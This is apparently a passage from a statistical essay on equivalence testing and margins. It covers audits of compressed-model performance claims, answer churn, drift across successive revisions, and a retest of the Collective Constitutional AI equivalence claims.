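The changes affected which proposals ranked highest. The proposals in the top 30% differed by 39% between versions, 35 percentage points more than between repeat runs of the same version. Correcting for the average change would not have helped, because a formula for converting old scores into new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

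### The audit of compressed models

The most detailed evidence on cancellation comes from Singh's audit of August 2026. Developers often announce that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, and Singh asked whether a reader could check such announcements. Singh fixed the search rules and a list of 17 claims before calculating any verdicts. The claims came from seven research papers, seven official model cards or blog posts, and three vendor documents. One dropped out because the sentence recorded for it did not appear in its source.

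None of the remaining 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten relied on words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. Three sources released question-by-question results for other tests, but none did so for the tests behind its claim, so outsiders couldn't rerun any of the comparisons.

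Five of the 16 could not be assessed numerically. Singh calculated that ten of the other 11 had enough questions to support a 2-point margin. The exception was the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. That result is uncertain because no source reported the paper's churn, so Singh estimated it from other comparisons. Correcting the power error described earlier raises the requirements by 39%, to about 2,790 questions for the GPTQ paper, so fewer than ten may have had enough questions.

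The number of claims that fell short changed several times during the audit. At one stage, Singh set each source's margin to the largest difference that source had reported, and five claims appeared to have too few questions. Singh later withdrew that method because those differences were measured results, not standards that anyone had set, and returned to a margin of 2 points for every claim.

In the wider collection of 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12%, about five times the median change in score of 2.2 percentage points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones. The developer could truthfully have reported no change in accuracy, although about a third of the results had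 changed.

Cancellation was even stronger between two compressed versions of the same model. In one comparison, the scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Across eight such comparisons, the median ratio of churn to net change was 12.7. The closer two averages are, the less their difference reveals about individual items, which is a problem for anyone trying to show that two generators are interchangeable.

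Singh doesn't accuse any source of making a false claim, and 16 sources are too few to represent the field. Churn isn't harmful in itself, and some would appear even if the same model took the test twice or new participants judged the same menu. An organizer should check how much churn between menus exceeds churn between repeat runs.

### Menus too alike to differ

Two language models that receive the same instructions may write almost the same menu. Suppose 45 of the 50 statements on each menu match in substance. If replacing a whole menu would move support for a rule by 20 points, and the effect is proportional to the share replaced, changing five statements would move it by only 2 points. In a large study, the two menus would probably pass as equivalent at a 5-point margin. That result would show that support doesn't depend much on those five statements, but readers could easily take it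 to mean that the choice of model doesn't matter.

People's answers can also be too coarse to show a difference. When a newer version of the model Mistral Small graded the research proposals in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, it gave 93% of them the same score, though it wrote a specific explanation for each. The score gap between sound and flawed reference proposals shrank from 0.73 standard deviations with the older version to 0.24 with the newer one. Two graders that behaved like this would agree almost perfectly while doing little to separate sound proposals from flawed ones.

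Participants who agree with every statement create the same problem. An organizer can detect them by including pairs of conflicting statements, such as one that puts the common good first and one that puts individual liberty first. If 80% of people agree with both, their votes give little information about what they want, and similar votes on two menus are weak evidence that the result is stable.

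The third menu suggested earlier, which is already known to shift answers, would reveal either problem. For a rule about refusing dangerous requests, the organizer could fill this menu with complaints about censorship and check in a pilot that it lowers support by, say, 8 points. If the main study finds this menu equivalent to the others at a 5-point margin, something is wrong with the study. The size of the known difference matters, because detecting a 40-point shift would show only that the study can detect very large shifts.

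The control in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* had a difference of 0.033, a suitable size for a margin of 0.03. The interval for that difference reached down to 0.025, so the data don't show that it exceeded the margin, although the paper describes the control as clearly outside the equivalent group. A somewhat larger difference or more test data would have made the control more convincing.

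### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer revises its menu every year, and each revision lowers support for a rule by 3 points. Each comparison with the previous year's menu can pass at a 5-point margin. After five revisions, support has fallen by 15 points, from 60% to 45%, so most people no longer support the rule even though every yearly comparison passed.

A loose margin is more likely to make an unstable result look stable in a large study than in a small one. A true shift of 3 points passes the equivalence test about 21% of the time with 1,000 people per menu, because the interval usually extends beyond the margin, and about 89% of the time with 10,000. At the larger size, all five comparisons pass more than half the time if each uses new samples.

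Biocreep, described earlier for generics, can also happen across a series of new drugs. If a new drug is slightly worse than the existing one and then becomes the standard in the next trial, its successor can be slightly worse again. In the example of heart-attack drugs, three successive drugs that each raised the death rate by 0.9 points would all be within the margin of 1.05 points. Together they would raise it by 2.7 points, which is more than streptokinase's whole benefit of 2.6 points, so the last drug would be no better than a placebo.

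Small differences also add up across places. Isager and Fitzgerald give the example of a company that treats any change of less than $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales as practically zero. That may be sensible for one branch, but a sales tactic that lowers monthly sales by $9,000 at each of 100 branches loses the company $900,000 a month.

A developer could divide the total drift it would accept by the number of planned revisions. Five points over five revisions allows 1 point per revision, and testing against that margin would require the 41,000 people per menu mentioned earlier. Comparing every new menu with the original requires far fewer people. Giving the original menu to part of each year's sample also separates the menu's effect from real changes in public opinion, which comparing new votes with old ones could not do.

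### Retesting the Collective Constitutional AI models

In the abstract of their paper, Huang and colleagues describe the models trained on the public constitution and on Anthropic's as performing equivalently in language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness. They set no margin, but readers can estimate from the published scores the smallest margin at which each claim of equivalence would pass.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a system from chess in which a lead of *D* points corresponds to an expected win rate of

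1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The harmlessness scores were 0 for the public-constitution model and 22 for the other, each ±8.9. If the ± figures are 95% limits and the two errors are independent, each score has a standard error of 8.9/1.96, or 4.5, and the difference has a standard error of 6.4. The 90% interval for the difference is then

22 ± 1.645 × 6.4 = 11.4 to 32.6 Elo

The smallest passing margin is therefore about 33 Elo. With a gap that size, one model would win 54.7% of comparisons. The table shows the same calculation for all four measures. The MMLU and GSM8K calculations assume the standard test sets of 14,042 and 1,319 questions and that the two models' answers are independent.

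| Measure | Observed difference | 90% interval | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.1 points | −0.8 to 1.0 | 1.0 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.4 points | −1.9 to 2.7 | 2.7 points |
| Helpfulness | 2 Elo | −8.9 to 12.9 | 13 Elo (win rate 51.9%) |
| Harmlessness | 22 Elo | 11.4 to 32.6 | 33 Elo (win rate 54.7%) |

Most people would accept the claim about general knowledge at a margin of 1 point. Because both models answered the same questions, the margin actually required is probably smaller. If their answers differed about as often as those in Singh's typical comparisons, the required margins would be about 0.6 points for MMLU and 1.7 points for GSM8K.

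The harmlessness claim is weaker, and the calculation may make it look stronger than it is. The published table doesn't define the ± figures, but the number of comparisons suggests that they are standard errors. Raters made 500 comparisons for each pair among three models (the third was Claude Instant 1.2). If each comparison was a single independent choice, the difference between two scores should have a standard error of about 12.7 Elo. Two standard errors of 8.9 combine to 12.6, which is almost the same. The smallest passing margin would then be about 43 Elo, a win rate of about 56%. If raters made several choices in each conversation, there would be more data, and the ± figures could be 95% intervals.

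The verdict could depend on which reading is correct. An organizer who counted anything under a 55% win rate as a near-tie would have a margin of about 35 Elo, so the models would pass on the first reading and fail on the second. The paper calls the 22-point gap "only just statistically significant", but this doesn't settle the matter, because the gap is 3.4 standard errors on the first reading and 1.7 on the second. The errors in the two scores may also be correlated, since both are measured against Claude Instant, and a positive correlation would lower both margins somewhat.

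The labels are also inconsistent, with the text calling the measure harmlessness and the table calling it harmfulness. The text then says the result shows that people found the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more *helpful*. A symmetric equivalence test ignores direction, so it gives the same answer whichever label is right, but the answer from a non-inferiority test would depend on the label. If higher scores mean less harm, the public constitution may have made its model less safe by up to 33 Elo. If they mean more harm, it made the model safer.

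These margins account only for chance variation in the questions and the raters' choices, not for variation between training runs. Based on the published figures, the claim of equivalence is reasonable for general knowledge. For mathematics and helpfulness, whether it is reasonable depends on the purpose of the comparison, and for harmlessness it requires a generous margin.

### How null claims in economics fare

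One can also reverse the retest by asking how wide a margin would have to be for a whole field's claims to pass. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) did this for articles published in five leading journals between 2020 and 2023. The abstracts of 158 articles contained 279 claims that some effect was absent or negligible, and almost 73% of these claims were unqualified, as in "*D* has no effect on *Y*."

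Fitzgerald could reproduce the estimates behind 135 of these claims and tested them with margins based on common benchmarks for a "small" effect, such as 0.2 standard deviations. These margins are lenient, since 0.2 standard deviations is about 10 percentage points for a rule with 60% support. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates still failed the equivalence tests.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't show that an effect exists, and many of the estimates were imprecise. Almost a third came from analyses with less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The analyses found no clear effect, but the evidence was often too weak to show that there was none.

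Researchers seem to know this. Fitzgerald surveyed 62 of them, and the median respondent thought a failure rate of about 11 to 13% would be acceptable but expected 35 to 38%. Bringing the actual rate down to an acceptable level would require a margin so wide that nearly 75% of published effects in economics would count as practically zero.

An organizer can use the same calculation to check any proposed margin, by applying the margin to earlier comparisons in which people agree that the wording or the choice of options mattered. If the margin would have classed most of those effects as zero, it is too wide. Fitzgerald also recommends asking independent experts or stakeholders for the smallest effect they would care about, to prevent what the paper calls "ROPE-hacking", which means adjusting the region of practical equivalence until a result passes.

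### Margins so tight that nothing passes

Campbell and Gustafson warn that a margin that is too large makes a claim of equivalence meaningless, while one that is too small leaves the test with little power. The table shows both problems for 1,000 people per menu and support near 60%.

| Margin | Chance of passing if the menus make no difference | Chance of passing if the second menu shifts support by 6 points |
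|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0% | 0% |
| 4 points | 14% | Less than 1% |
| 5 points | 48% | 2% |
| 7 points | 88% | 12% |
| 10 points | More than 99% | 57% |

No margin in the table works well for an organizer who cares about a 6-point shift. With a 5-point margin, more than half of the menus that make no difference fail, and with a 7-point margin, about one in eight of those that shift support by 6 points pass. A larger sample solves this problem: with 3,000 people per menu and a 5-point margin, 98% of menus that make no difference would pass, compared with fewer than 1% of those that shift support by 6 points.

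Failures of this kind are common in Singh's collection. At a 2-point margin, about 5% of older-model comparisons and 17% of newer-model comparisons counted as equivalent. Another 69% of the older and 78% of the newer comparisons showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Treating those failures as proof that compression damages models would be the economists' mistake in reverse.

Running the same menu twice is the best check for a margin that is too tight for the study, because the repeat run should pass the test. If repeat runs usually fail, a failure with different menus can't be attributed to the menus. The organizer can also check for a margin that is too loose by testing a menu known to shift support, which should fail. If the repeat run fails, the organizer can recruit more people, choose a quantity that varies less between runs, or publish the interval without a verdict.

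### What a report has to publish

Singh proposes a five-item reporting standard for compressed models: a declared margin, an equivalence test at that margin, churn alongside the net change, the sample size compared with the size required, and per-question results. Public-input reports need additional items because more people have an interest in the margin and there is less agreement about how to set it. The table shows a hypothetical report for a rule with 62% support on one menu and 59% on the other.

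| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Margin | 5 percentage points in either direction |
| Reason | The developer requires 60% support, and a pilot found 65% |
| Author | A panel of 40 members of the public, with no access to the votes |
| Date | Fixed on March 3; voting opened on March 20 |
| Interval | 90% interval from −0.6 to 6.6 points, with 1,000 people per menu |
| Smallest passing margin | 6.6 points, so the result is inconclusive at 5 |
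| Item-level changes | Support for all 20 rules on both menus, and on a repeat run of the first |

Readers who disagree with the panel can use the smallest passing margin to apply their own standard without redoing the analysis. It shouldn't replace the declared margin, because it is chosen after the data are known.

Item-level results need the most work but expose the most problems, because outsiders can use them to look for canceled changes, test a single group or rule, and try another way of scoring. In a small side experiment, Singh changed only the software that extracted the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6% even though the text was identical. Because scoring choices can matter this much, a report on public input should include the rules for coding statements into ideas and for sorting people into groups. Individual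 votes can identify people in small groups, so the organizer may need to anonymize the data, as Huang and colleagues did, or publish only totals for some groups.
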